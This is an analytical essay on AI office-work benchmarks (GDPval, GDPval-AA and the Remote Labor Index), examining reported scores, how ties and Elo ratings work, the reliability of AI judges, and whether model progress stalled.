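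Score gains from better prompting don't answer the claim that the models themselves had stopped improving. If OpenAI had kept o3 and only written better prompts for it, scores would have risen for a while even though the model hadn't improved. The rise from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with the same tools is the evidence against that claim, because it is too large for the known effects of effort and prompting to explain.

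Training matters more than tools to the claim that models improved only on exams. If a model has memorised the gold tasks, GDPval is just another exam. But a model that has practised similar work and learned to check its spreadsheets has acquired a skill, as a trainee would. Newport complained that post-training lifts particular benchmarks without large leaps in practical ability. The scaffold-specific gains fit his description, but the gains on OfficeQA don't, and the Tencent and Fudan models also improved on all four other work tests the researchers tried.

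## GDPval scores after September 2025

On 11 December 2025, OpenAI reported that its new model, GPT-5.2 Thinking, won or tied 70.9 percent of its GDPval comparisons, up from 38.8 percent for GPT-5, released four months earlier. The score rose to 83.0 percent with GPT-5.4 in March 2026 and to 84.9 percent with GPT-5.5 in April.

| Model | Company | Reported | Wins or ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
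| GPT-5 | OpenAI | September 2025 | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | September 2025 | 47.6% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | December 2025 | about 54% | about 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | December 2025 | about 60% | about 40% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | OpenAI | December 2025 | 70.9% | 29.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | December 2025 | 74.1% | 25.9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | OpenAI | March 2026 | 70.9% | 29.1% |
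| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | March 2026 | 83.0% | 17.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | March 2026 | 82.0% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April 2026 | 84.9% | 15.1% |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | April 2026 | 82.3% | 17.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | April 2026 | 80.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | April 2026 | 67.3% | 32.7% |

"Thinking" is OpenAI's name for the reasoning version of GPT-5.2. "Pro" models are slower and meant for harder questions, and GPT-5.3-Codex specialises in programming.

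OpenAI says that human experts judged GPT-5.2's work. Its announcements of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026) don't describe the judges, but both present the scores as part of the same series, so the method was presumably the same.

OpenAI gave no GDPval score for GPT-5.1, which it released between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2. Some of the December jump may therefore have come a month earlier.

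### Three ways to count the December jump

OpenAI published GPT-5.2's results under three scoring rules, and the size of the jump depends heavily on which one a reader picks.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Pro | Change, GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins or ties | 38.8% | 70.9% | 74.1% | +32.1 |
| Clear wins | 35.5% | 49.8% | 60.0% | +14.3 |
| "No ties" | 37.1% | 61.0% | 67.6% | +23.9 |
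| Ties (implied) | 3.3% | 21.1% | 14.1% | +17.8 |
| Losses (implied) | 61.2% | 29.1% | 25.9% | −32.1 |

Per 100 comparisons with a professional's work, GPT-5.2 Thinking won 14 more than GPT-5 and tied 18 more. More than half of the 32-point rise in the headline score, which counts both wins and ties, therefore came from deliverables that graders rated only as good as the professional's.

OpenAI doesn't define the "no ties" score. Counting each tie as half a win gives 60.4 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking, close to the reported 61.0. Dropping the ties gives 63.1 percent, so OpenAI can't have used that method. OpenAI labels the other two scores "ties allowed", so graders may have had to pick a winner for this one. If so, GPT-5.2 Thinking won about 53 percent of the comparisons that would otherwise have been ties, which suggests that graders who rated the deliverables equal saw little difference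 between them.

GPT-5.2 Thinking was clearly above parity, with clear wins in 49.8 percent of comparisons and losses in 29.1 percent. A model at parity with the same share of ties would have had a wins-or-ties rate of 60.6 percent and a clear-win rate of 39.5 percent. GPT-5.2 Thinking exceeded both rates by about ten points, and its "no ties" score was eleven points above the 50 percent mark. The only standard it missed was a majority of clear wins, by 0.2 points, and GPT-5.2 Pro met that standard as well.

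The gap between wins and losses is more than three times its standard error, even on a cautious estimate, so the choice of tasks is unlikely to explain it. OpenAI called GPT-5.2 Thinking its "first model that performs at or above a human expert level". This was correct for GDPval's well-specified tasks when the model was compared with the professionals who wrote them.

### Why ties became so common

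Better work alone doesn't easily explain GPT-5.2 Thinking's 21.1 percent tie rate. Suppose that, in the bell-curve model of quality gaps, graders call a tie whenever the gap is smaller than some threshold. GPT-5's results imply a threshold of about 0.04 units, at which even a model exactly as good as the professionals would tie only 3.5 percent of the time. GPT-5.2 Thinking's results imply a threshold of about 0.28 units, more than six times as large.

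The bell curve is a simplification, but the calculation suggests that something changed besides the average quality of the work. Several things could have contributed to the ties, to the rise in the score, or to both:

- GPT-5.2's work may have been more consistent. The black squares in GPT-5's PDFs gave graders an easy reason to prefer the professional's work. Without such faults, more pairs of deliverables may have looked equal. But the spread in quality would have had to shrink to about a sixth of its former size to explain all the ties.
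- The graders or their instructions may have changed. OpenAI's December table repeats GPT-5's score from the September launch chart, so the graders who judged GPT-5.2 apparently didn't judge GPT-5 again. A new instruction about when to call a tie could have moved many verdicts.
- GPT-5.2 had better tools. OpenAI notes beside the result that GPT-5.2 Thinking has tools in ChatGPT that GPT-5 Thinking lacks, and the release introduced new spreadsheet and presentation features.
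- OpenAI ran GPT-5.2 Thinking at "heavy" reasoning effort, the highest setting available in ChatGPT Pro.
- OpenAI may have trained GPT-5.2 on similar work, as it had already done with an experimental version of GPT-5.

Better-looking files could have affected scores on most of the test because, according to The Decoder, over 80 percent of the deliverables are in PDF, Excel or "other" formats. OpenAI quotes a judge who praised one GPT-5.2 output for its "surprisingly well designed layout" but also found minor errors in it. However, the prompt that removed black squares from GPT-5's output had raised its win rate by only 5 points.

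OpenAI's figures aren't enough to separate these causes. OpenAI could check whether grading has changed without much effort by having its current graders judge some of GPT-5's old deliverables.

Until then, the "no ties" score is the safest of the three for comparing GPT-5 with GPT-5.2. If graders start calling ties more often, some wins and losses become ties, so the wins-or-ties rate rises and the clear-win rate falls even though the quality of the work hasn't changed. A score that splits ties evenly changes much less.

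Claude's results also limit how much of OpenAI's gain a change in grading could explain. GPT-5 trailed Claude Opus 4.1 by 8.8 points in September, while GPT-5.2 Thinking led the newer Claude Opus 4.5 by about 11 in December. More generous graders would have raised both companies' scores, so they can't easily account for a swing of about 20 points. If Claude Opus 4.5 was at least as good as its predecessor, most of that swing has to come from improvements in OpenAI's model, its tools or the way OpenAI ran it.

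### Smaller gains near the top

OpenAI's best score rose by 7.8 points a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Thinking, then 4.4 a month to GPT-5.4 and 1.2 a month to GPT-5.5. Much of this slowdown comes from the percentage scale. A model that halves its loss rate gains 30 points if it starts from 60 percent, but only 7.5 if it starts from 15 percent.

The bell curve also implies that equal improvements in quality add fewer points as scores rise. GPT-5.4 scored 12.1 points higher than GPT-5.2 Thinking, which corresponds to about 0.4 units of quality. Another 0.4 units would add only about 8 points, and the next 0.4 about 5.

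Some slowdown remains after the scores are converted into units of quality. The pace falls from 0.20 units a month to 0.15 and then to 0.05. But GPT-5.5 followed GPT-5.4 by only seven weeks, and its 1.9-point gain is about the size of the standard error, so the true change could be anything from a small decline to an improvement at the earlier pace. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.4 at a higher effort setting ("xhigh") than GPT-5.2, which gave it a slight advantage.

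Scores on an internal OpenAI test of spreadsheet modeling for investment banking flattened similarly, rising from 68.4 percent for GPT-5.2 Thinking to 87.3 percent for GPT-5.4, then to 88.5 percent for GPT-5.5. Scores on both tests may have been nearing the highest achievable, or GPT-5.5 may be only slightly better than GPT-5.4 at this kind of work.

Wins-or-ties rates are also poor at separating strong models. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro was only 3.2 points ahead of GPT-5.2 Thinking on wins or ties but 10.2 points ahead on clear wins, because it turned many ties into wins. In 2026, the Pro versions of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 scored 1.0 and 2.6 points lower on wins or ties than the standard versions. These differences could easily be chance, and the Pro models may still have had more clear wins, but readers can't check because OpenAI gave only wins-or-ties rates for these models.

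For the same reason, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of GPT-5.4's 12.1-point gain came from wins rather than ties. If its share of ties stayed at 21 percent, its clear-win rate was about 62 percent.

### Whether a win rate has an upper limit

Patwardhan and colleagues had described the lack of an upper limit as one of GDPval's advantages. Seven months later, GPT-5.5 scored 15.1 points below 100%, similar to GPT-4's 14-point gap on MMLU.

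The highest achievable score is probably below 100 percent, because graders disagree. If there were no ties and graders gave the majority verdict 82 percent of the time, a model whose work most experts preferred on every task would still score only 82 percent. GPT-5.5's score includes ties, and graders probably agree more often when one deliverable is much better, so 82 percent isn't a hard limit. But some of GPT-5.5's remaining losses must come from differences in graders' tastes, which no improvement in the model would remove.

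OpenAI hasn't published human-graded scores against a model baseline, the remedy Patwardhan and colleagues proposed, but a table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) suggests how much headroom this would create. The table includes results from GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis' version of the test, in which an AI model judges the work and each model gets an Elo rating, a relative score computed from wins and losses against other models. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model of July 2026, is rated 254 points above GPT-5.5. Under the standard Elo formula, it would win about 81 percent of comparisons between the two.

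So the authors were right that the method can outlast the human baseline. Their claim doesn't hold for the number OpenAI actually reported.

Harder tasks can also restore a test's room to measure improvement. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) introduced *GDPx*, a test on which the best model scores 12 percent. It covers areas such as chip design, quantitative trading and biology, and deliberately leaves out government, real estate and insurance. Kan and colleagues consider it a mistake to build a general benchmark around shares of GDP, because they expect AI revenue to be concentrated at first in sectors that can use the best models profitably. Their approach is sensible for comparing new models, but it gives up the breadth that made GDPval useful for measuring improvement at ordinary office work.

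### OpenAI's reporting after April 2026

OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, published on 26 June 2026, contained no GDPval score, but OpenAI promised a wider set of results at launch. The launch announcement on 9 July included the GDPval-AA ratings but no human-graded score. It gave the most prominence to Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional workflows in 55 fields.

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, a model released in September 2026, doesn't list a GDPval score of either kind. It reports scores on Agents' Last Exam of 59.3 percent for Astra and 53.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

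At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was reasonable to feel "we are now in the AGI era". OpenAI defines AGI by whether systems outperform people at most economically valuable work. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) called GDPval "the missing number" and its absence odd. On 28 October, EconoTimes (2026) similarly argued that the published results don't establish Astra's performance across the broad range of work that GDPval covers. That is correct, but a GDPval score wouldn't have settled whether Astra meets OpenAI's definition, because GDPval leaves out most of the parts of a job that aren't clearly specified assignments.

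OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained the change. When it stopped using SWE-bench Verified in February, it published its reasons and recommended a replacement in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Possible reasons for the GDPval change are that expert grading is expensive and that a nearly saturated score makes poor publicity. But the test would still have been useful. A model with half of GPT-5.5's losses would have scored about 92 percent, a gain well beyond chance, and the clear-win rate probably had more room to rise.

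There is little reason to suspect that OpenAI was hiding a decline. GPT-5.6 Sol did far better than GPT-5.5 on GDPval-AA, and in September Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.1 Sol scored 5 points higher than GPT-6 Sol on a newer version of that test.

The loss mainly affects anyone who wants to track a long trend. OpenAI's announcements of GPT-5.6 and Astra give no Agents' Last Exam scores for its 2025 models, so those results can't extend the GDPval trend that began with GPT-4o. Agents' Last Exam scores for the same model also differ between OpenAI's tables. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 40.5 percent in the July table and 48.7 percent in the September one, a larger change than the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

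### What the later scores do to the stall claim

The December results are evidence against the view that GPT-5 marked the start of a plateau. Even the clear-win rate, which rose the least of the three, gained 14.3 points in four months. That is 3.5 points a month, about twice the average pace from GPT-4o to GPT-5 under the more generous wins-or-ties rule.

The later rounds also show trends for companies other than OpenAI, which the first round did not. The score of Anthropic's best tested model rose from 47.6 percent to about 60 percent and then to 80.3 percent within nine months. Google's rose from below o3's 35.2 percent to about 54 percent and then to 67.3 percent. By April 2026 the best models from all three companies were above parity, provided that fewer than about a third of Gemini 3.1 Pro's comparisons were ties.

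A point gained on GDPval in 2026 is weaker evidence of AI progress than a point gained in the first round, because by then the gold tasks were public and companies were competing on their scores. OpenAI also says that in GPT-5.4 it put "a particular focus" on spreadsheets, presentations and documents, which are types of file that GDPval requires. In a separate test, people preferred GPT-5.4's presentations to GPT-5.2's 68 percent of the time, partly because they looked better and had more visual variety. Clients would value that too, but a better-looking presentation doesn't necessarily contain better analysis.

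Some observers didn't trust GDPval. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the December release, quotes Peter Wildeford, who thought the test was "kinda fake" and was waiting for results from METR and from an index of remote work. It also quotes Adam Karvonen, who knew manufacturing and had found Claude Opus "completely awful" at the tasks he gave it, although it scored near parity with people in that field on GDPval.

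Karvonen's experience is a useful warning that doesn't contradict the GDPval result. The gold subset has only 25 manufacturing tasks, and they come from purchasing agents, shipping clerks and production supervisors as well as engineers. A model can write a good purchasing memo and still be very bad at planning how to machine a part. His complaint is also about the level of an old score, so it would undermine the trend only if newer models did no better on his tasks.

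None of the later scores test the claim that AI's improvement had no use at work, because a grader who prefers GPT-5.5's budget to an accountant's cannot know whether an employer would have used it.

### How the autumn 2025 forecasts turned out

Extending the roughly linear trend that Patwardhan and colleagues reported would have given predictions that were much too low, though they made no forecast themselves. At the average pace from GPT-4o to GPT-5, the score would have been about 46 percent in December 2025 and wouldn't have reached GPT-5.2's 70.9 percent until February 2027. It would have reached GPT-5.5's score in autumn 2027, about a year and a half after that model did. GPT-5.2's "no ties" score is still 15 points above the trend line.

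Schrittwieser, the Anthropic researcher who had used GDPval to argue against a slowdown, predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of 2026. GPT-5.2 matched them on average across GDPval more than a year before that deadline. OpenAI's announcement doesn't break the result down by sector, so GPT-5.2 may have been well ahead in some industries and behind in others. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 was losing only 15 percent of comparisons overall, so it is unlikely to have trailed the professionals in most industries.

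His forecast that models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks by the end of 2027 came true even further ahead of its deadline. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 Pro won 60 percent of its comparisons outright, which counts as "frequently" on almost any reading, at least for tasks like GDPval's.

He also expected models to be able to work alone for a full eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. GDPval can't test this because its score doesn't measure how long a model can keep working. The best evidence in OpenAI's announcements is Expert-SWE, an internal set of programming tasks that OpenAI estimates would take a person a median of 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1 percent on it in April 2026. If that is the share of tasks solved, GPT-5.5 must have solved almost half of the tasks longer than 20 hours, even if it solved every shorter one. The forecast was therefore right for programming by the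 standard METR's trend uses, which is success at least half the time. This doesn't show that it was right for other professions, and an employee who failed a quarter of long assignments would still need supervision.

Two less formal predictions also proved correct within three months. Mollick had expected the next generation of models to beat the experts on average, and Clark had expected models to be better than many people at these tasks soon. Clark also expected strange effects on the economy, which GDPval scores can't confirm or rule out.

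## AI judges in place of expert graders

Having experts grade every new model would be far too slow and expensive. By July 2026, a leaderboard that uses AI judges on the same tasks had at least 312 entries, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*. Grading that many entries the way OpenAI graded its first seven models, with 1,980 hour-long comparisons per model, would take one person about 300 years of full-time work. It would cost about $25 million, even at the lowest hourly rate OpenAI paid.

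AI judges make it affordable to grade models often. They can also extend the trend beyond April 2026, when OpenAI published its last human-graded scores, and let outsiders check OpenAI's numbers. These uses depend on whether the judges' choices roughly match those of professionals.

### OpenAI's automated grader

An automated grader is an AI model that judges deliverables in place of a human expert. OpenAI built one from GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. It receives the request, the reference files, two deliverables and a rubric, and picks the better one of the two deliverables. People trained in rubric writing drafted the rubrics, and someone from the task's occupation reviewed them. An AI model then suggested refinements, and an expert checked every revision.

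Patwardhan and colleagues measured how often the AI grader agreed with the experts, using the same formula they used for agreement between two experts. The AI grader agreed with an expert 65.7 percent of the time on average, while two experts agreed with each other 70.8 percent of the time.

The five-point gap understates how much less reliable the grader is than a human expert. In a simple model where every comparison is equally hard, an expert gives the verdict most experts would give about 82 percent of the time, and the grader does so about 74 percent of the time. The grader would therefore make almost one and a half times as many mistakes.

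An AI judge's mistakes are also harder to average out. Three experts have different blind spots, so their majority verdict is right more often than any one expert's. Running the same AI model three times helps less, because it tends to repeat its mistakes. If the judge overrates long executive summaries, every model that writes them will benefit, no matter how many verdicts OpenAI collects.

If the AI judge's mistakes were purely random, they would also understate a real improvement more than experts' disagreements do. A true rise from 30 to 70 percent would appear as a rise from about 37 to 63 percent in experts' grades and from about 40 to 60 percent in the AI judge's.

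The grader also can't reliably grade 12 of the 220 gold tasks, which are excluded from the agreement figures. It has no internet access, so it can't judge a task that requires finding music online. It can run only Python, which rules out three of the five software development tasks. It also struggles with sounds other than speech, and missing fonts can change how a professional's document appears to it.

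OpenAI made the grader public but still recommends human experts, and doesn't consider it a full substitute for them.

### Self-preference

The grader agreed with experts less often when grading the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with self-preference, the tendency of AI models to favour their own responses.

The grader's agreement with experts falls for any strong model, but model strength can't fully explain the differences here. The grader came closest to matching how often experts agree with each other when it judged models from other companies, including Claude Opus 4.1, the strongest of the seven.

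Self-preference could arise in two ways, and removing names from the files prevents neither. A judge may have learned the same idea of a well-organised memo as the model it is judging. It may also share that model's errors. If GPT-5 misunderstands a tax rule when it writes a budget, a judge built from GPT-5 may misunderstand the rule too and accept the budget as correct.

The agreement figures don't prove that the grader was too generous to OpenAI's models, because a grader that was too harsh on them would also disagree with experts. OpenAI could settle this by publishing each model's win rate as judged by the grader and as judged by experts.

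If the grader favours models similar to itself, it is particularly unsuitable for measuring a trend in OpenAI's own models. GPT-5 presumably resembles a GPT-5 judge more than GPT-4o does, so scores could rise just because newer models are more like the judge. OpenAI's headline scores for the first round don't have this problem because they come from human graders.

### How GDPval-AA works

GDPval-AA uses the same 220 public tasks, but AI judges compare the models with each other instead of with professionals. The version that Artificial Analysis ran in November 2026 works as follows:

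1. Each model does every task once in Stirrup, the firm's own scaffold. It can run code, search the web, open pages and, if it can process images, look at them. It has up to 250 turns, each consisting of one message and any tool use that goes with it.
2. The firm pairs two models' deliverables for the same task and randomly labels them A and B. It begins with varied pairings and later concentrates on models with similar ratings, whose comparisons are the most informative.
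3. One of three AI judges reads the request, the reference files and both deliverables, and decides which is better or calls a tie. The judges are GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Gemini judges all tasks that involve audio or video.
4. The firm calculates the set of ratings that best fits all the verdicts.

Every model works in the same scaffold, so a difference between two models can't come from one company's better file-creation feature, as it could in OpenAI's first round.

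Testing every model in the same scaffold can still favor some of them, because models tend to do better in the scaffold they trained with. Entries also differ in reasoning effort. In late November, Claude Fable 5.2 was rated 1830 at maximum effort and 1753 at the "xhigh" setting.

Artificial Analysis isn't entirely disinterested. Its year-end report for 2025 advertises subscriptions for AI labs and other customers. But it has less reason than OpenAI to want a particular model to win.

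### What an Elo rating means

The difference between two Elo ratings predicts how the models would do against each other. If one model's rating is *d* points higher, its expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

Claude Opus 5.5 had a rating of 1866 in late November 2026, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had 1600. The difference is 266 points, so Claude's expected score against DeepSeek is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.665)), or about 82 percent. A tie counts as half a win, so Claude could reach 82 percent by winning 82 of 100 comparisons and losing 18, or by winning 74, tying 16 and losing 10.

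The actual share of verdicts in Claude's favour may be somewhat lower, because Artificial Analysis now estimates the models' strengths with Crowd-BT, a method that allows for unreliable judges. If judges reversed one verdict in ten at random, a model with an expected score of 82 percent would win about 76 percent of the verdicts.

Only differences between ratings matter, because adding 500 points to every model's rating would change no prediction. Artificial Analysis therefore has to fix the scale by choosing one model's rating. It chose 1600 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and that number doesn't correspond to any particular quality of work.

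### Ratings of 2025 models

The first version of GDPval-AA used a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, and compared models only with each other. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article about the January 2026 update that added the test to the firm's main index, reports that GPT-5.2 led with a rating of 1428, while Claude Opus 4.5 had 1399 and GLM-4.7, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had 1185. GPT-5 probably ranked between Claude and GLM, since *GDPval Leaderboard* (2025), an unofficial compilation at gdpval.pages.dev, lists it at 1303 in mid-December.

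GPT-5.2 also led Claude Opus 4.5 in OpenAI's human-graded results. In GDPval-AA, GPT-5.2's expected score against Claude is only 54 percent, a lead small enough to be chance. Still, its first place there helps OpenAI's case because another firm built the scaffold and Google made the judge, Gemini 3 Pro. Any self-preference in the judging was not enough to rank Gemini 3 Pro first.

The improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 is much clearer. The December compilation lists GPT-5.2 at 1474, 171 points above GPT-5, which implies a score of 73 percent against the older model. OpenAI's human-graded "no ties" scores were 37.1 percent for GPT-5 and 61.0 percent for GPT-5.2. Converted to ratings with the same formula in reverse, these scores put GPT-5 about 92 points below the professionals and GPT-5.2 about 78 above them, a difference of about 170.

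A match that close is partly luck, because each rating in the compilation has a margin of error of around 50 points. Still, the match makes it unlikely that more generous graders or new ChatGPT features produced most of the December jump, since GDPval-AA used neither. Extra computation may account for part of the jump, because GPT-5.2 ran at a higher effort setting than GPT-5.

A longer trend is possible if all the ratings come from one version on one day. The wiki article copies the first version's leaderboard as it stood on 1 July 2026:

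| Model | Rating | Expected score against GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 348 | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 1294 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1452 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1619 | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1674 | 90% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1769 | 94% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1890 | 97% |

These ratings are strong evidence against a plateau after GPT-5, because they rise steadily among models from two companies. OpenAI's human-graded score rose only 1.9 points from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, but on GDPval-AA, GPT-5.5 would score 63 percent against GPT-5.4 at the same effort setting. Much of the apparent slowdown was therefore probably because the human-graded wins-or-ties rate had little room left to rise, unless the AI judge was rewarding something that professionals don't value.

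The 946-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is harder to believe, since the human-graded scores imply a gap of only about 250. GPT-4o was probably at a disadvantage because GDPval-AA requires a model to work through many steps with tools. On the later v2.1, according to Artificial Analysis, GPT-4o used 268,000 output tokens (short pieces of text) in total, the fewest of any model. That is only about 1,200 per task, including any code, so it was hardly using the scaffold. The gap therefore measures improvement at working as an agent as well as at writing memos and budgets.

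In the letter that opens Artificial Analysis's year-end report (2025), the founders recall that several months earlier they called rumours of an AI slowdown greatly exaggerated. They write that opening with that point again in early 2026 "seems ridiculous". They were describing AI as a whole, but the GDPval-AA ratings support their view for office work.

### Why ratings from different versions don't form a trend

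Artificial Analysis has changed the test or its scale several times:

| Version | Date | Judges | How the scale was fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | By January 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | No human baseline |
| v2 | June 2026 | A rotating panel of AI models | Human performance at 1000 |
| v2, revised | September 2026 | A panel of AI models | A new anchor |
| v2.1 | By late November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 |

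With v2, Artificial Analysis (2026) also raised the limit on each task from 100 turns to 250. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) changed how it chose pairings as well as the anchor, to keep ratings more stable when new models were added.

A model's rating can change a lot between versions of Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA Leaderboard*. In early June, Claude Opus 4.8 was rated 1890 and GPT-5.5 was rated 1769. Later that month, their ratings on v2 were 1638 and 1531. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reported a rating of 1861 for Claude Opus 5 on v2, but the model's rating on v2.1 was 1730. A chart that combined the versions would show the top rating falling from 1890 in June to 1866 in November, as if the leading models had gotten worse.

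Subtracting a constant wouldn't reliably fix this. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 fell by 252 and 238 points, so a correction of about 245 would roughly align those two, but it could be badly wrong for weaker models or for models that make unusually good use of 250 turns. The new judges may also prefer different work than the old ones did. The v2 panel itself must have changed since v2 launched in June, because two of the current judges were released later.

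Moving from v2 to v2.1 is less of a problem, since Artificial Analysis says the change affected only the scale and largely kept the order of the models. It is still safest to compare old and new models within one version, which is possible because Artificial Analysis has run GPT-4o on v2.1.

Ratings can also change within a version. Claude Fable 5 was rated 1818 when v2 launched and roughly 1756 in July, although the wiki article that gives both figures doesn't mention any change to the model. This is normal for a relative rating, because new competitors and new verdicts change every model's estimate.

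### The leaders in late November 2026

On 26 November 2026, six companies had models among the top fifteen entries. These were their best results, with 95 percent margins of error:

| Model | Company | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 1866 ± 26 |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 1857 ± 25 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 1856 ± 27 |
| Qwen4 Max | Alibaba | 1809 ± 24 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (October version) | DeepSeek | 1746 ± 21 |
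| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 1733 ± 24 |

The three leading models were effectively tied. Claude Opus 5.5's nine-point lead over Muse Wonder Full gives it an expected score of 51 percent against that model, and the margins of error are much larger than that lead. OpenAI had no model in the top fifteen. OpenAI's first round of GDPval included no Chinese models, so GDPval-AA shows much better how widely the ability to do these tasks has spread.

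Self-preference could easily decide the order of the top three. Suppose each judge adds ten percentage points to the expected score of models from its own company. Claude judges about a third of comparisons, so Claude models would gain about three percentage points overall, or 23 Elo points. Meta and Moonshot models would get no such gain, because neither company has a judge on the panel. But self-preference can't explain the whole ranking, since OpenAI and Google each have a judge and neither is near the top.

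Artificial Analysis checked a similar panel for self-preference on Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, and reports "minimal bias". That is only partly reassuring for GDPval-AA, where judges choose the better of two documents. This leaves more room for taste than the legal test, where judges decide whether a document meets narrow criteria.

Artificial Analysis removed GDPval-AA from its main index, the Intelligence Index, in version 5.0 and now publishes it separately. The test had the largest weight in version 4.1, at 20 percent. A likely reason for the removal is that GDPval's tasks are public. When the firm announced version 4.2 in September, it said it was giving more weight to private test sets to stop companies gaming the results. The index now includes AA-Briefcase, the firm's own test of longer office projects.

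### Comparing models with professionals

An Elo rating based only on comparisons between models can't show how close their work is to a professional's. If every model wrote unusable legal memos, the best of those models would still have the highest rating.

Setting human performance at 1000 in v2 was supposed to solve this, but the result doesn't fit OpenAI's human grading. GPT-5.5's rating of 1531 implies an expected score of 95.5 percent against people. Human experts rated its work as good as or better than the professionals' in 84.9 percent of comparisons. Even with every tie counted as a win, that rate corresponds to a lead of 300 points, not 531.

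Several things could explain the difference. GPT-5.5 may have done better in Stirrup than in OpenAI's test. The AI judges may be more consistent than human graders, whose disagreements pull scores towards 50 percent. The AI judges may also prefer machine-made work, which would largely cancel out when two models compete but would inflate every model's lead over people.

Ethan Mollick criticised v2 as soon as it came out for relying on AI judges and for not making clear what the human rating meant, according to Blockchain.News' *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026). The mismatch with OpenAI's results supports both criticisms. It casts much less doubt on the ranking of the models, which doesn't depend on where the human rating falls. v2.1 removed the human anchor, so the scale again only compares models with each other.

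Artificial Analysis could make its ratings much more informative by having professionals judge a few hundred of the same pairs and publishing how often they agree with the panel. It doesn't appear to have done so. OpenAI's 66 percent agreement rate is no substitute, because it applies to a different judge that used a rubric to grade models from 2025.

Checking for invented facts, as the legal test does, may make AI judges more useful. Harvey, the legal AI company behind the test, found that invented facts were a primary reason experts preferred one otherwise thorough document to another. Artificial Analysis therefore has one AI model look for statements in each document that contradict the source files or have no basis in them, and a second model try to refute each finding. One serious invented fact reduces the task's score to zero. GDPval-AA has no such step, so its judge may still prefer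 a polished report that contains a made-up figure.

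## Tests of whole freelance projects and multi-step office work

In September 2025, the best model won or tied nearly half of its GDPval comparisons with professionals. A month later, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported that the best AI agent completed only 2.5 percent of freelance projects well enough for a client to accept the work. The two tests seem to measure much the same thing, since both use paid computer work and compare the AI's deliverable with a professional's. Differences between models don't explain the gap, because GPT-5 scored 39 percent on GDPval and 1.7 percent on the Remote Labor Index.

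Most of the gap between GDPval and the Remote Labor Index probably comes from the kind of work they test. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, while Remote Labor Index projects often require things like 3D models, animations and floor plans, which the AI models of 2025 were very bad at making. This explanation fits the evidence better than the more obvious ones, which are the length of the projects and the strictness of the marking.

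### How the Remote Labor Index works

The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, built the test mainly from work that freelancers had already done. They recruited 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. The freelancers supplied 550 projects. After several rounds of review and some additions from other sources, the final set had 240 projects.

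Each project consists of a brief, the files needed to do the work, and the deliverable that the professional made. In one project, a freelancer spent 60 hours making a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five animations of their features. In another, a freelancer spent 30 hours arranging "Singing in the Rain" for a particular list of instruments.

The projects cost $633 and took 28.9 hours on average, with medians of $200 and 11.5 hours. They are longer than GDPval's tasks, but the averages work out to about $22 an hour, compared with about $54 for GDPval by OpenAI's estimates.

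Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires talking to the client, such as tutoring, or working in a team, such as project management. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web browser, such as back-end programming. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Brand and Burnham point out that the need to see or hear the result skews the test towards multimedia. This requirement also removes some of the programming work at which models were strongest.

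Only ten of the projects are public, so contamination is much less of a risk than with GDPval's gold subset.

### When a project counts as complete

Three evaluators judge each AI deliverable, and the majority decides. Each evaluator reads the brief, looks through the AI's deliverable and the professional's, and decides whether the AI's satisfies the brief as well as the professional's and whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's deliverable passes. Mazeika and colleagues first tried rubrics but found that a design could satisfy every criterion and still fall short of professional standards.

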